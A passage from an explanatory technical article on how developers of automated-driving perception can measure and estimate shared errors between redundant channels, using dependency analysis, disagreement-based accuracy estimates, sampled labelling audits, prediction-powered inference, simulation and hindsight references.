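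| Shared information | Do both rely on the same map or sensor? | a map with a missing road edge |
| Shared resource | Do both need the same computer or power supply? | an overloaded graphics processor that drops video frames |
| Environment | Can the same ice, water or dirt affect both? | the A321's frozen sensors |
| Development and maintenance | Do both depend on the same specification, training data or workshop procedure? | the rinse before the Perpignan crash |

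This analysis works well when engineers can trace the link through a wiring diagram, parts list or maintenance schedule, but it is less suited to learned components. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a neural network that misses a bicycle in the rain may be running as its developers built it. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

Two networks can also err together when engineers can find no link between them in the design. Even with different architectures and separate training images, both may have high error rates on the same hard cases, such as a half-hidden pedestrian. In the experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, separate training images reduced the correlation but left it above 0.5. Engineers could correctly conclude from a dependent failure analysis that two such networks share no components or data, even though most of the networks'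 errors would still coincide.

The result is also mainly qualitative. Engineers can use it to remove a shared power supply, but not to estimate whether one in a hundred or one in a thousand of one network's misses will coincide with a miss by the other. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers not assume independence and, where possible, estimate correlation from experimental data. They also suggest using sensors from different manufacturers, different machine-learning platforms and training sets, and a testing team independent of the developers. Dividing the operating conditions by type of difficulty can help too, because two channels may complement each other in one setting and fail together in another.

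A developer would have to repeat this work when the software changes. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that retraining can improve a network's average performance while introducing errors in situations it used to handle correctly. Retraining both channels on the same new data could introduce the same error in each, even if tests of the previous versions had found little correlation.

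## Can agreement predict accuracy when errors are not independent?

If labels are too scarce to remeasure the correlation after every update, developers need to replace independence with another assumption. Machine-learning researchers have proposed methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data even when networks share errors. Some assume that the networks' confidence is reliable, and others assume that a relationship found in labelled data also holds in new data. Most of these methods are for image classifiers, but several recent ones estimate the accuracy of the object detectors used in vehicles.

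### Two training runs of one network

Training a neural network twice on the same images produces slightly different networks, because the starting weights and the order of the images are usually random. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that two such networks disagree on new images about as often as each one is wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal had observed this in 2020 for networks trained on separate images. The table gives averages over 100 networks trained to classify the CIFAR10 photographs.

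| What differs between the runs | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The match between the disagreement rate and the error rate is surprising because the disagreement rate could have been anything from zero, if the networks made identical errors, to twice the error rate, if they were never wrong on the same image. With yes-or-no answers, an exact match means that each network makes half of its errors on images that the other also gets wrong. If errors are rare, the Pearson correlation between the two networks' errors is then about 0.5. If those rare errors were independent, the disagreement rate would be almost twice the error rate.

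### Why disagreement can equal error

Jiang and colleagues attribute the match to calibration. Suppose a developer trains a pedestrian detector many times and groups the frames by the share *q* of the trained detectors that report a pedestrian. The detectors are collectively calibrated if, for every value of *q*, a pedestrian is present in a share *q* of the frames in that group.

Two randomly chosen runs disagree if the first reports a pedestrian and the second does not, or the other way round. Each case has a probability of *q*(1 − *q*), so

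disagreement rate = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

A single run can be wrong in two ways. In the share *q* of frames with a pedestrian, it misses the pedestrian with a probability of 1 − *q*. In the remaining frames, it raises a false alarm with a probability of *q*. Adding these gives

error rate = *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

For example, if 90% of the runs report a pedestrian on each of 100 frames and the runs are calibrated, 90 of the frames contain one. An average run misses nine of these pedestrians and raises nine false alarms on the ten empty frames, so its error rate is 0.18, the same as the disagreement rate. Because the two rates are equal for every *q*, they are equal over the whole recording.

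Now suppose that only 60 of the 100 frames contain a pedestrian. An average run misses six pedestrians and raises 36 false alarms, for an error rate of 0.42. The runs give the same answers as before, so the disagreement rate is still 0.18.

The frames on which no run reports a pedestrian matter more for safety. Here *q* is 0 and the runs never disagree, so by assuming calibration, the method assumes that none of these frames contains a pedestrian.

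Calibration also implies equal numbers of misses and false alarms, as in the first example. If a developer tunes a detector to accept more false alarms than misses, there is no longer reason to expect disagreement to equal error. The explanation applies to runs of one training procedure, but a vehicle's channels may differ in their sensors and software.

### Calibration under changed conditions

Jiang and colleagues prove that the average gap between disagreement and error cannot exceed a measure of the runs' calibration error. In the experiment in the table, the gap was one to three percentage points, and this upper bound was four to ten. They acknowledge that measuring the calibration error takes labels, so a developer without labels can't use the bound unless they already know that the runs are calibrated.

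They also compared disagreement with error on pictures of the same seven classes in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For networks pretrained on a large set of photographs, disagreement was still close to error for most combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

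Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular, because the developer has to know that the runs are calibrated on the data whose labels are missing. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR10 and tested them on its test images and on a set that adds images from another source. Calibration was worse on the second set, and on both sets it deteriorated as disagreement increased. In a vehicle, the estimate would therefore be least trustworthy where developers most want it, such as in fog or an unfamiliar city.

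However, Kirsch and Gal also found that the actual gap between disagreement and error levelled off as disagreement increased, even though calibration kept worsening. Their results confirm that disagreement and error are closely related, but cast doubt on calibration as the explanation. Without an explanation, developers have little basis for predicting when the relationship will fail.

### A line fitted across many networks

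Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, replaced the assumption of calibration with a pattern they had observed across hundreds of networks. When accuracy under new conditions depends linearly on accuracy under familiar ones, agreement between pairs of networks usually follows almost the same line. Since measuring agreement takes no labels, they use its line to predict accuracy:

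1. Measure the accuracy of several networks on labelled images from familiar conditions.
2. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on these images and on unlabelled images from the new conditions.
3. Convert all the rates with the probit transform, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, following the normal distribution.
4. Fit a line that predicts a pair's agreement under the new conditions from its agreement under the familiar ones.
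5. Apply this line to each network's familiar accuracy and convert the result back into a percentage.

In one test, the new images were CIFAR10 photographs with artificial fog. The agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. An accuracy of 95% on the familiar images becomes 1.645 after the transform. The line maps this to 1.192, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.3% on the foggy images. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%, so the estimate is less than one point too high.

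A refined version also uses each network's agreement with the others under the new conditions, which requires at least three networks. The table compares its average error with that of a simpler method, which uses the agreement rate as its estimate of accuracy. The fit is 1 if the agreement rates lie exactly on a line.

| New images | Fit of the agreement line (R²) | Error of the line method | Error of agreement used directly |
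|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 remake, version 10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 points | 6.0 points |
| CIFAR10 remake, version 10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 points | 5.4 points |
| ImageNet remake | 0.993 | 2.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Artificial fog | 0.996 | 1.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Artificial snow | 0.974 | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 points | 9.0 points |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 points | 7.4 points |
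| Tissue samples | 0.226 | 5.5 points | 6.8 points |

Using agreement directly as an estimate of accuracy assumes that disagreement equals error. This estimate was off by several points on most of these sets, so the 2021 finding does not extend reliably to changed data and networks of different designs. The line method did better on every set, but it was still off by about five points on the wildlife camera and tissue sample sets, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line.

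Baek and colleagues point out that a developer can check for such failures without labels by seeing whether the agreement rates lie on a line. This check is useful but can miss failures. On the second CIFAR10 remake, the agreement rates lay almost perfectly on a line, but the line for accuracy had a significantly different slope, and the estimates were off by 3.9 points. Detecting this difference requires labels from the new conditions.

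A common cause could produce a larger difference between predicted and true accuracy, because it raises agreement here as it did in the three-channel example. If the only change is that every network misses the same pedestrians on 5% of frames, a pair that used to agree on 95% of frames now agrees on 95.25%. The agreement rates still lie close to a line, which predicts that a network with 95% accuracy will stay about that accurate, but its true accuracy falls to 90.25%.

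Baek and colleagues also found that the two lines matched for neural networks but not for random forests and other older kinds of model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended the test to adapted pretrained models. The lines could still match, but some ways of varying the adaptation left the models too similar under new conditions for this to happen. Channels that start from the same pretrained model might have this problem too.

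### Looking for the greatest disagreement

In 2023, Rosenfeld and Garg proposed a more cautious method that estimates how low accuracy could be. It trains a second network, called a critic, to agree with the tested network on familiar images and disagree with it as often as possible on new ones. The upper limit for the error rate on the new images is the error rate on familiar images, plus the increase in the critic's disagreement rate from familiar to new images, plus an allowance for sampling error.

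This limit is valid only if the correct labels contradict the tested network no more than the critic does, after accounting for how much each disagrees with the network on familiar images. Mishra and Liu (2025) point out in *ODD* that where familiar and new images overlap, the critic has to both agree and disagree with the network on similar images. They adjust the critic's training for this overlap and report that their estimates were more accurate on a wide range of benchmarks and the limits remained reliable.

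*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) stresses that the accuracy of the limit depends critically on how well the method estimates this disagreement. Training uses a substitute for the disagreement rate that is easier to optimize, but an inconsistent substitute may fail to find the greatest disagreement even with unlimited data. If the critic finds too little disagreement, the upper limit can be lower than the true error rate.

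### Estimating the accuracy of object detectors

Object detectors need different measures because they locate objects as well as classify them. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which combines the share of reported boxes that are right with the share of real objects found. It runs from 0 to 100, and detectors score higher if their boxes fit the objects more tightly.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimate mAP from how far a detector's boxes move when some of its internal values are randomly set to zero (*Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*). They run the detector once with this change and once without it, pair the boxes from the two runs and measure their overlap. Using labelled image sets that they altered in various ways, they fit a line that converts the average overlap into mAP, then apply it to a dataset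 that they left out of the fitting.

The tests covered ten vehicle datasets, including the driving datasets BDD, Cityscapes and KITTI, and nine pedestrian datasets. For vehicles, the typical error was 2.25 points, compared with 4.46 for the best of five methods adapted from image classification. For pedestrians, it was 3.29 points, compared with 3.42. Some individual errors were large. On the pedestrian dataset CityPersons, the estimate was off by 6.3 points when the true score was only 11.8.

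*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon et al., 2025) avoids the second run by comparing a detector's final boxes with the ones it discarded. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, then keeps only those with the highest confidence. If many confident proposals surround a confident final box, the detection is probably right. If the proposals cluster around a final box with low confidence, the detector has probably marked a place where there is no object.

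They compared their method with five others, using four detectors and the same collections of vehicle and pedestrian datasets. The table gives the average error in points of mAP.

| Basis of the estimate | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Final and discarded boxes (Yoo and colleagues) | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| Box stability | 6.94 | 6.22 |
| Share of boxes with high confidence | 7.74 | 7.43 |
| Share of boxes with low entropy, a measure of uncertainty | 8.62 | 7.56 |
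| Share of boxes above a fitted confidence threshold | 9.17 | 6.62 |
| Average confidence | 9.27 | 6.03 |

The text of the paper gives 5.03 and 3.60 for the new method, but the individual results average to the values in the table.

The comparison also shows how much these estimates depend on the labelled images used to fit them. For one vehicle detector, box stability was off by 3.11 points when Yoo and colleagues fitted the line to images altered in the original way, and by 13.50 points when they fitted it to images with simulated noise, blur, fog, snow and similar damage. They tested both lines on unaltered images from the dataset left out of the fitting, so the difference comes from the fitting images. The same change raised the error of their own method from 2.99 to 6.57 points.

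Neither method can measure an object if the detector proposes no box for it. The estimates reflect such misses only indirectly, because detectors with unstable or doubtful boxes also tended to miss more objects in the labelled data. Yang, Wang and colleagues warn that the relationship may fail on very difficult images, where the detector produces few boxes to compare.

### Choosing between two detectors

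To tell whether a new detector is better than an old one, a developer needs only a ranking. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) alters the appearance of each image several times, for example by simulating different weather, without moving any objects. The detector whose boxes overlap more across the altered images gets the higher score.

One test compared two detectors, both trained on general photographs, on KITTI. It excluded images on which the F1 score, calculated from labels, showed no clear winner. It also excluded images on which the two detectors' consensus scores were close. On the remaining images, the consensus score and F1 gave the same winner in 94.7% of cases, but these were only 36% of the images with a clear F1 winner. When the consensus score was used on more images, covering 67% of those with a clear F1 winner, the two measures matched in 75.1%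 of cases. Without labels, a developer could not exclude the images with no clear F1 winner, so some comparisons would be between detectors that are about equally good.

Manoharan and colleagues support the score with a simple model of one object. If a detector finds the object in each altered image with probability *p*, its results on two altered images match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². When *p* is above one half, this probability increases with *p*, so a better detector is more consistent. But the model also assumes that the results on altered versions of one image are independent. A pedestrian half hidden in the original is half hidden in every version, so the detector could miss the pedestrian each time.

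The model counts two misses as agreement, but the actual score gives a pair of images 0 if the detector finds nothing in either. This avoids rewarding a detector for missing everything, although it penalizes one that correctly reports an empty road. A detector that always reports the same ghost object on that road would score higher. Like Selva Kumar's object scores, the score also ignores unmatched boxes, so a detector that consistently finds one car out of five can score as high as one that finds all five.

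### From average accuracy to dangerous misses

With an accurate enough estimate of two channels' mean error rate, a developer could subtract half their disagreement rate from it to get the joint error rate. The earlier example with difficult frames had 2,501 joint errors per million frames.

Baek and colleagues' smallest reported average error for the line method is 0.27 points, on microscope images of cells. If an estimate of the mean error rate in the example were off by that much, the calculated number of joint errors could range from zero to about 5,200 per million frames. The estimates for detectors are even less precise, and mAP cannot be used in this calculation because it is not an error rate.

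A detector can also have a serious weakness that hardly affects its average. Suppose one pedestrian in a thousand is crossing at dusk in dark clothes, and a detector misses every such pedestrian. This lowers the share of pedestrians it finds by 0.1 points. The typical error of the best pedestrian estimates in the comparison by Yoo and colleagues is more than 30 times as large. More unlabelled images would not help much. In tests by Yang, Wang and colleagues, the error fell only from about 2.5 points with little more than 50 test images to 2.25 points with up to 5,000.

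These measures are harder to use on single frames than on averages. Yang, Wang and colleagues found only a weak link between box stability and accuracy on individual images. *LFA* (2026) uses a detector's internal activity to predict whether the detector has made an error on the current frame. Earlier methods of this kind learned to predict the frame's mAP, which can hide a missed object because it averages over classes. *LFA* instead counts a frame as an error if the detector missed even one object. This is closer to what a warning system needs, but the predictor must be trained on labelled frames and may overlook kinds of misses that are absent from them.

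## How can a few labels, hindsight or a human driver fill the gap?

Without labels from the current drive, a developer can't measure how often two channels make the same mistake. A few thousand human labels are enough for a rough measurement if most of them come from frames where the channels agree. Later frames of the same drive and the reactions of a human driver can also reveal shared errors, though each of these references misses some of them.

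### An audit of a million frames

Suppose channels A and B each report whether a pedestrian is on the crossing, and they disagree on 2% of a million frames. People then label a random sample of the disagreements and another of the agreements.

| Frames | Total | Labelled | A wrong in sample | Estimated errors by A | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B disagree | 20,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 9,370–10,630 |
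| A and B agree | 980,000 | 3,000 | 6 | 1,960 | 720–4,260 |

A is wrong on about 1.2% of frames, with 1.0% coming from the disagreements and about 0.2% from the matching errors. B has the same error rate because it was wrong on the other half of the disagreements. The second row gives the joint error rate, which was missing when only the disagreement rate was known.

The limits come from the binomial distribution. A sample of 3,000 would contain six or more errors only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower limit, and six or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper limit. The upper limit is six times the lower one, so the estimate is rough, but it is enough to reject independence. Two channels with error rates of 1.2% and independent errors would make about 140 matching errors in a million frames, a fifth of the lower limit. The estimated correlation between the channels'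 errors is 0.15.

At five minutes a frame, the 4,000 labels take about 330 hours. Drawing frames at random from the whole recording would require about 16,000 labels to estimate A's error rate equally well. Sampling the two groups separately requires fewer labels because the comparison has already shown how many frames are in each. It doesn't reduce the number of labels needed to estimate the matching errors, since a labelled disagreement contains no information about them.

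The audit also depends on the labellers' accuracy. They can quickly recheck the six frames on which they contradicted both channels, but if they overlook a pedestrian whom both channels missed, the frame counts as correct. They are more likely to overlook the pedestrian if they start from one channel's boxes, so they should label the sample without seeing either channel's output.

### When the sample contains no errors

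An engineer who finds no errors in *n* independent frames can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, as in the calculation of kilometres driven without a fatal accident. If the 3,000 agreeing frames had contained no errors, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

To show that matching errors affect fewer than one in 10,000 agreeing frames, people would have to label 30,000 of those frames without finding a matching error, which takes 2,500 hours. If they found one, the upper limit on the error rate would rise to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of frames labeled, and they would need about 47,000 frames. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million labels. An audit can therefore expose a shared weakness that causes frequent errors, but it cannot demonstrate the very low error rates that a release decision requires.

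The 3/*n* rule applies only to independent frames, and consecutive frames are far from independent. At ten frames a second, a pedestrian whom both channels overlook for three seconds produces 30 matching errors, and an empty road produces just as many nearly identical correct answers. If a sample consists of clips with *m* frames each, and the correlation between errors within a clip is *r*, its effective size is

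effective frames = *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

For 100 clips of 30 frames and an *r* of 0.5, the 3,000 labelled frames provide only as much information as 194 independent ones. If they contained no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.5%, instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 independent frames would give.

Choosing single frames at random avoids most of this loss within one recording, but a million frames at ten a second cover only 28 hours of driving. If none of those hours were foggy, labelling more of the frames would not help the engineer estimate how often the channels fail together in fog. For a claim about future driving, the number of separate journeys, places and weather conditions matters more than the number of frames.

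### Many machine labels and a few human ones

Automatic labels are cheap but biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine them with a small human-labelled sample that corrects the bias:

estimate = mean machine answer on unlabelled frames − mean difference between machine and human answers on labelled frames

Suppose offline labelling software processes a million frames, and its output differs from channel A's on 1.4% of them. People label another 4,000 frames, chosen at random from the same drives. On these, the software's output differs from A's 52 times, and A is wrong 48 times.

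| 4,000 human-labelled frames | Software contradicts A | Software matches A |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong | 40 | 8 |
| A right | 12 | 3,940 |

The software has overstated A's errors by four frames in 4,000, or 0.1 percentage points. Subtracting this from 1.4% gives an error rate of 1.3%. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 √(variance of the differences/*n* + variance of the machine answers/*N*)

where *n* is the number of labelled frames and *N* the number of unlabelled ones. Here it is ±0.22 points, compared with ±0.34 points for the human labels alone. Achieving the narrower interval with human labels alone would take about 9,400 of them.

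The software shares eight errors with A, but they don't bias the estimate, because the human labels show how common such errors are. The correction works only if the software's answers are independent of the human-labelled sample, a condition that *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also emphasizes. If the developer had trained the software on those 4,000 frames, it would look more accurate on them than elsewhere, and the correction would be wrong.

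Poor machine labels can make the estimate less precise. If the software had wrongly contradicted A on 80 of the labelled frames instead of 12, the interval would grow to about ±0.46 points, wider than without the software. A later version of the method multiplies the machine answers by a factor *λ*. When *λ* is 0, only the human labels count. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, and with a suitable *λ* its variance is never greater than that of an estimate from the human labels alone.

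A similarity score can't replace the labelling software for counting errors that both channels make, because the score is just as high when the channels agree on a wrong answer as when they agree on a right one. The software reduces the number of labels needed only if it detects some of these shared errors.

### Uses in driving and robotics

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, applied a closely related method, control variates, to real driving, with a simulator in the role of the labelling software. The researchers reconstructed 138 real intersection events in the simulator and simulated 781 more. They measured the closest distance to another vehicle, and the real and simulated values had a correlation of 0.995. Adding the simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 83%. The same precision would otherwise have required 807 real events.

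The percentage reduction in variance cannot exceed the square of the correlation between real and simulated results, however many simulations the engineers run. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated tracking errors was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%.

These estimates require a simulated counterpart for each real event. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, removed this requirement by training a network to predict a test's result from the scene and from tests in other settings. In one case, they estimated the average path error in Germany of a planner trained and tested on American roads. Using the American results and 86,848 German scenes without test results reduced the variance of the estimate by 15–20%. In another case, which used closed-loop simulation in place of real driving, they had tested the newest version of a planner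 on 200 scenes and each of five earlier versions on 1,000. Using the earlier results reduced the variance by 38.4%, making the estimate as precise as one from about 325 tests of the newest version alone.

Tests on robot arms have shown similar savings. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) combined a small number of robot trials with a larger number of simulations and needed 20–25% fewer robot trials. They also describe a case in which the simulator differed too much from reality to help.

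All these studies estimate averages, and none measures how often two channels overlook the same pedestrian. The frames in the final calculation must also be a fair sample of the driving being assessed. *Sim2Val* warns that companies often favour interesting or safety-critical scenes when they collect data.

### Choosing what to label by disagreement

Collecting labels selectively is useful for finding errors rather than counting them. In Machida's test with handwritten digits, only some of the models read 373 of the images correctly. A reviewer of those images would find one of the neural network's errors in every nine images, compared with one in 92 for images chosen at random, but would miss all 66 errors that the three models shared. No published driving study appears to measure how many labels selecting cases by model disagreement saves.

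A sample chosen this way gives the wrong error rate unless the engineer corrects for the selection. In the audit, A was wrong on 506 of the 4,000 labelled frames, or 12.7%, ten times its estimated error rate. To correct for this, the engineer weights each labelled frame by the number of frames it represents, which is 20 for a disagreement and 327 for an agreement. The 500 errors among the disagreements then count as 10,000, and the six among the agreements count as 1,960, as in the table.

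*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) extends this to choosing which frames to label based on a model's uncertainty. Each frame has its own probability *π* of being labelled, which is higher when the model is less certain about that frame. When a person labels a frame, the calculation divides the difference between the human and machine answers by *π*.

Weighting cannot correct for frames that have no chance of being labelled. If engineers label only disagreements, they will estimate A's error rate at 1.0% and find no matching errors, however many they label. A very small chance is not much better. If they labelled 98 of the 980,000 agreements, each matching error in the sample would count as 10,000. About four in five such audits would find no matching errors, and the rest would overestimate the number of matching errors at least fivefold.

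Li, Zrnic and Candès found the same weakness in survey data (*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, 2025). They estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate with a model whose uncertainty estimates were poor. Surveying the people the model was most uncertain about gave less precise results than surveying people at random. A mixture of the two did better than either. Ma and Candès also call active inference brittle when uncertainty estimates are noisy, and propose learning the labelling strategy from data (*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, 2026).

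The best probability of labelling a frame is proportional to the square root of the machine's expected squared error on that frame. In the audit, this makes labelling about 11 times as likely for a disagreement as for an agreement. But agreements are 49 times as common, so they should get about 3,260 of the 4,000 labels and disagreements only 740. An engineer who assumed that errors were independent would expect only about 100 matching errors and divide the labels equally. That would leave only 2,000 labels for agreements, where an excess of matching errors would disprove the assumption.

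Selecting cases by disagreement also affects which errors remain. If engineers use the disagreements to eliminate half of the errors that only A makes, A's error rate falls from 1.2% to 0.7%, but the share of its errors that B also makes rises from 16% to 28%.

### What later frames can reveal

A vehicle usually gets a better view of an object as it approaches. In the nuScenes measurements by Cao and colleagues, the camera and lidar detectors were much less likely to both miss a nearby object than a distant one. If two channels detect a pedestrian at 15 metres whom neither detected at 40 metres, and nothing hid the pedestrian at 40 metres, the engineer can tell without a human label that both channels made the same error earlier.

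Later frames can also test a channel's earlier predictions. For example, if Waymo's software tracked the towed pickup in Phoenix correctly, later frames would soon have shown that its prediction was wrong. But this check cannot detect a constant error. If a calibration fault shifts every object half a metre to the left, it shifts both the prediction and the later observation, so they still match.

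*Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) uses hindsight to identify false emergency braking. It is hard to judge afterwards whether the braking was necessary, because the driver may have braked as well and prevented the collision. The paper's method constructs a hypothetical vehicle that follows the recorded path but keeps the acceleration the real vehicle had when the system predicted the collision, while the other road user moves as recorded. The braking counts as justified if the hypothetical vehicle would have hit the other road user and the real vehicle did not.

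They tested this rule on drone recordings in which cars drove almost 59,000 kilometres on German roads. A simple braking system used the recorded positions and speeds to predict each road user's movement over the next five seconds. It braked partially when a predicted collision was less than 1.6 seconds away and fully when it was less than 0.6 seconds away. Of the system's 358 interventions, the researchers excluded 108 because a road user left the recorded area too early and 46 because of suspected errors in the data. The rule classified 36 of the remaining 204 as justified and 168 as false.

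Three people with a background in automotive engineering judged the same events in top-down replays without camera images. All three gave the same answer on a five-point scale in 73% of cases. Before they saw the rule's verdicts, their ratings differed from the verdicts by 0.31 points on average, and from one another by about 0.4 points. After seeing the verdicts, they rated how much they agreed with them. The median rating was positive for more than 94% of events in each class, although knowing the verdicts may have influenced the ratings.

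For 36 of the 204 events, at least one labeller disagreed with the rule's verdict or was neutral. The rule had classified 21 of these as justified and 15 as false. It checks only whether the hypothetical vehicle would have hit the other road user, not how critical the situation was. In 18 of the 21 justified events, the driver was still accelerating or had only begun to brake lightly, and a slight change in acceleration or braking would have prevented the collision. In the 15 false events, a car passed close to a pedestrian, a cyclist or another road user. Betschinske and Peters suggest using the rule to support labellers and check their consistency, but do not yet recommend replacing human labelling with it.

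The braking system and the later reference used the same drone recordings, so they shared any tracking error. In 38 events, the recorded outlines of two road users overlapped as if they had collided. The rule counts such events as false braking because it cannot determine what happened. All three labellers missed one of them.

In a test vehicle, the reference would come from the vehicle's own sensors. If the system braked for a ghost object that soon vanished, later frames would reveal the error. If the ghost persisted and the driver happened to stop in front of it, the rule would count the braking as justified. The method also starts from interventions, so it cannot find cases where the system should have braked for a pedestrian but did not.

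### A human driver as the reference

A human driver does not share a channel's software, map or training labels, so if the driver brakes while both channels plan to continue, the channels may have made the same error. In the road test that Fu and colleagues describe, the software failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross. A second copy of the software would have made the same error, but the driver's takeover revealed it.

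Driessen, Siebinga and colleagues (2024) reversed this comparison in *How AI from Automated Driving Systems Can Contribute to the Assessment*, using openpilot to judge a human driver. They wanted to distinguish reckless hard braking from a justified reaction to an emergency, which insurers' fixed braking limits cannot do. The first author drove three scenarios in the CARLA simulator at a target speed of 50 km/h. Openpilot then processed the recorded video and vehicle data, and the researchers compared its desired speed with the driver's actual speed.

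| Scenario | What the driver did | Openpilot's desired speed |
|---|---|---|
| Calm: two buses block the road | braked gradually | fell at about the same time |
| Aggressive: the same two buses | braked hard at the last moment | fell well before the driver braked |
| Surprise: a bus emerges from behind a wall | braked hard at once | fell at about the same time |

The difference in speeds was largest in the aggressive scenario, so it distinguished the two cases of hard braking. Three recordings by one driver show that the comparison is possible, but not how often it would give the right answer. Some disagreement was also harmless, as on the empty road before the buses, where the driver went more slowly than openpilot would have but neither speed was necessarily wrong.

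A human driver can miss the same hazards as the automated system. In the surprise scenario, a wall hid the bus from both the driver and the camera, so neither could respond earlier. Darkness and glare can affect both similarly, and a person may overlook the same dark-clothed pedestrian as the channels. A planner that learned by imitating people may also share their habits, such as following too closely. The driver's speed is a poor reference for objects that require no reaction, since a driver who notices a pedestrian on the pavement may continue at the same speed. Driverless taxis have no human driver to use as a reference.

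### Checking a plan against the system's own map

A simple rule can identify some errors without a second opinion on what the vehicle should do. For example, a planned path is unsafe if it leaves the road or runs into another vehicle. Applying this rule requires a map of the surroundings, which in a moving vehicle comes from the system's own perception.

*DriveReferee* (Yu, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) simulates the vehicle following a plan and checks its four corners and centre at each step. It records a violation if any of these points leaves the drivable area or enters space that another vehicle occupies. The paper first runs this check on ground-truth maps and compares the verdicts with those of the official evaluator for NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. On 5,300 plans from scenes in which the paper's planner had failed, the two agreed on 91.0% of verdicts, while calling every plan safe would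 have matched the evaluator on 73.5%. The check found only 63% of departures from the drivable area, partly because it uses five points on a grid of 0.4-metre cells.

They then replaced the ground-truth map with one that a network had predicted from the front camera, and repeated the check for one plan in each of 12,146 scenes. The plans' smallest distances to the edge of the drivable area had a correlation of 0.895 between the two maps, but differed by 0.50 metres on average. The system looks for an alternative plan when this distance is 0.4 metres or less, so an error of that size could make a plan that barely stays on the road appear to have ample room, or cause a false alarm about a safe plan.

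The check was still useful with the predicted map. When it could replace the original planner's first choice with a second plan, it corrected collisions or road departures in 53 scenes and introduced them in nine. After Yu and colleagues trained the planner to prefer plans that passed the check on ground-truth maps, applying the check with predicted maps brought no further measurable gain. Applying it with ground-truth maps still improved the benchmark score by 0.08 points out of 100, which suggests that errors in the predicted map cancelled the remaining benefit.

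The planner and the predicted map both depend on the same front camera. If glare hides a parked car from that camera, the planner may choose a path through the car and the map may show the space as free. The measured correlation does not cover this case because it concerns only the edge of the drivable area, not the distance to other vehicles. The map also leaves out pedestrians, so even if everything on it were correct, it could not show that the planner had missed one. Yu and colleagues use the clearances only to rank plans on the same map, not as proof that a plan is safe.
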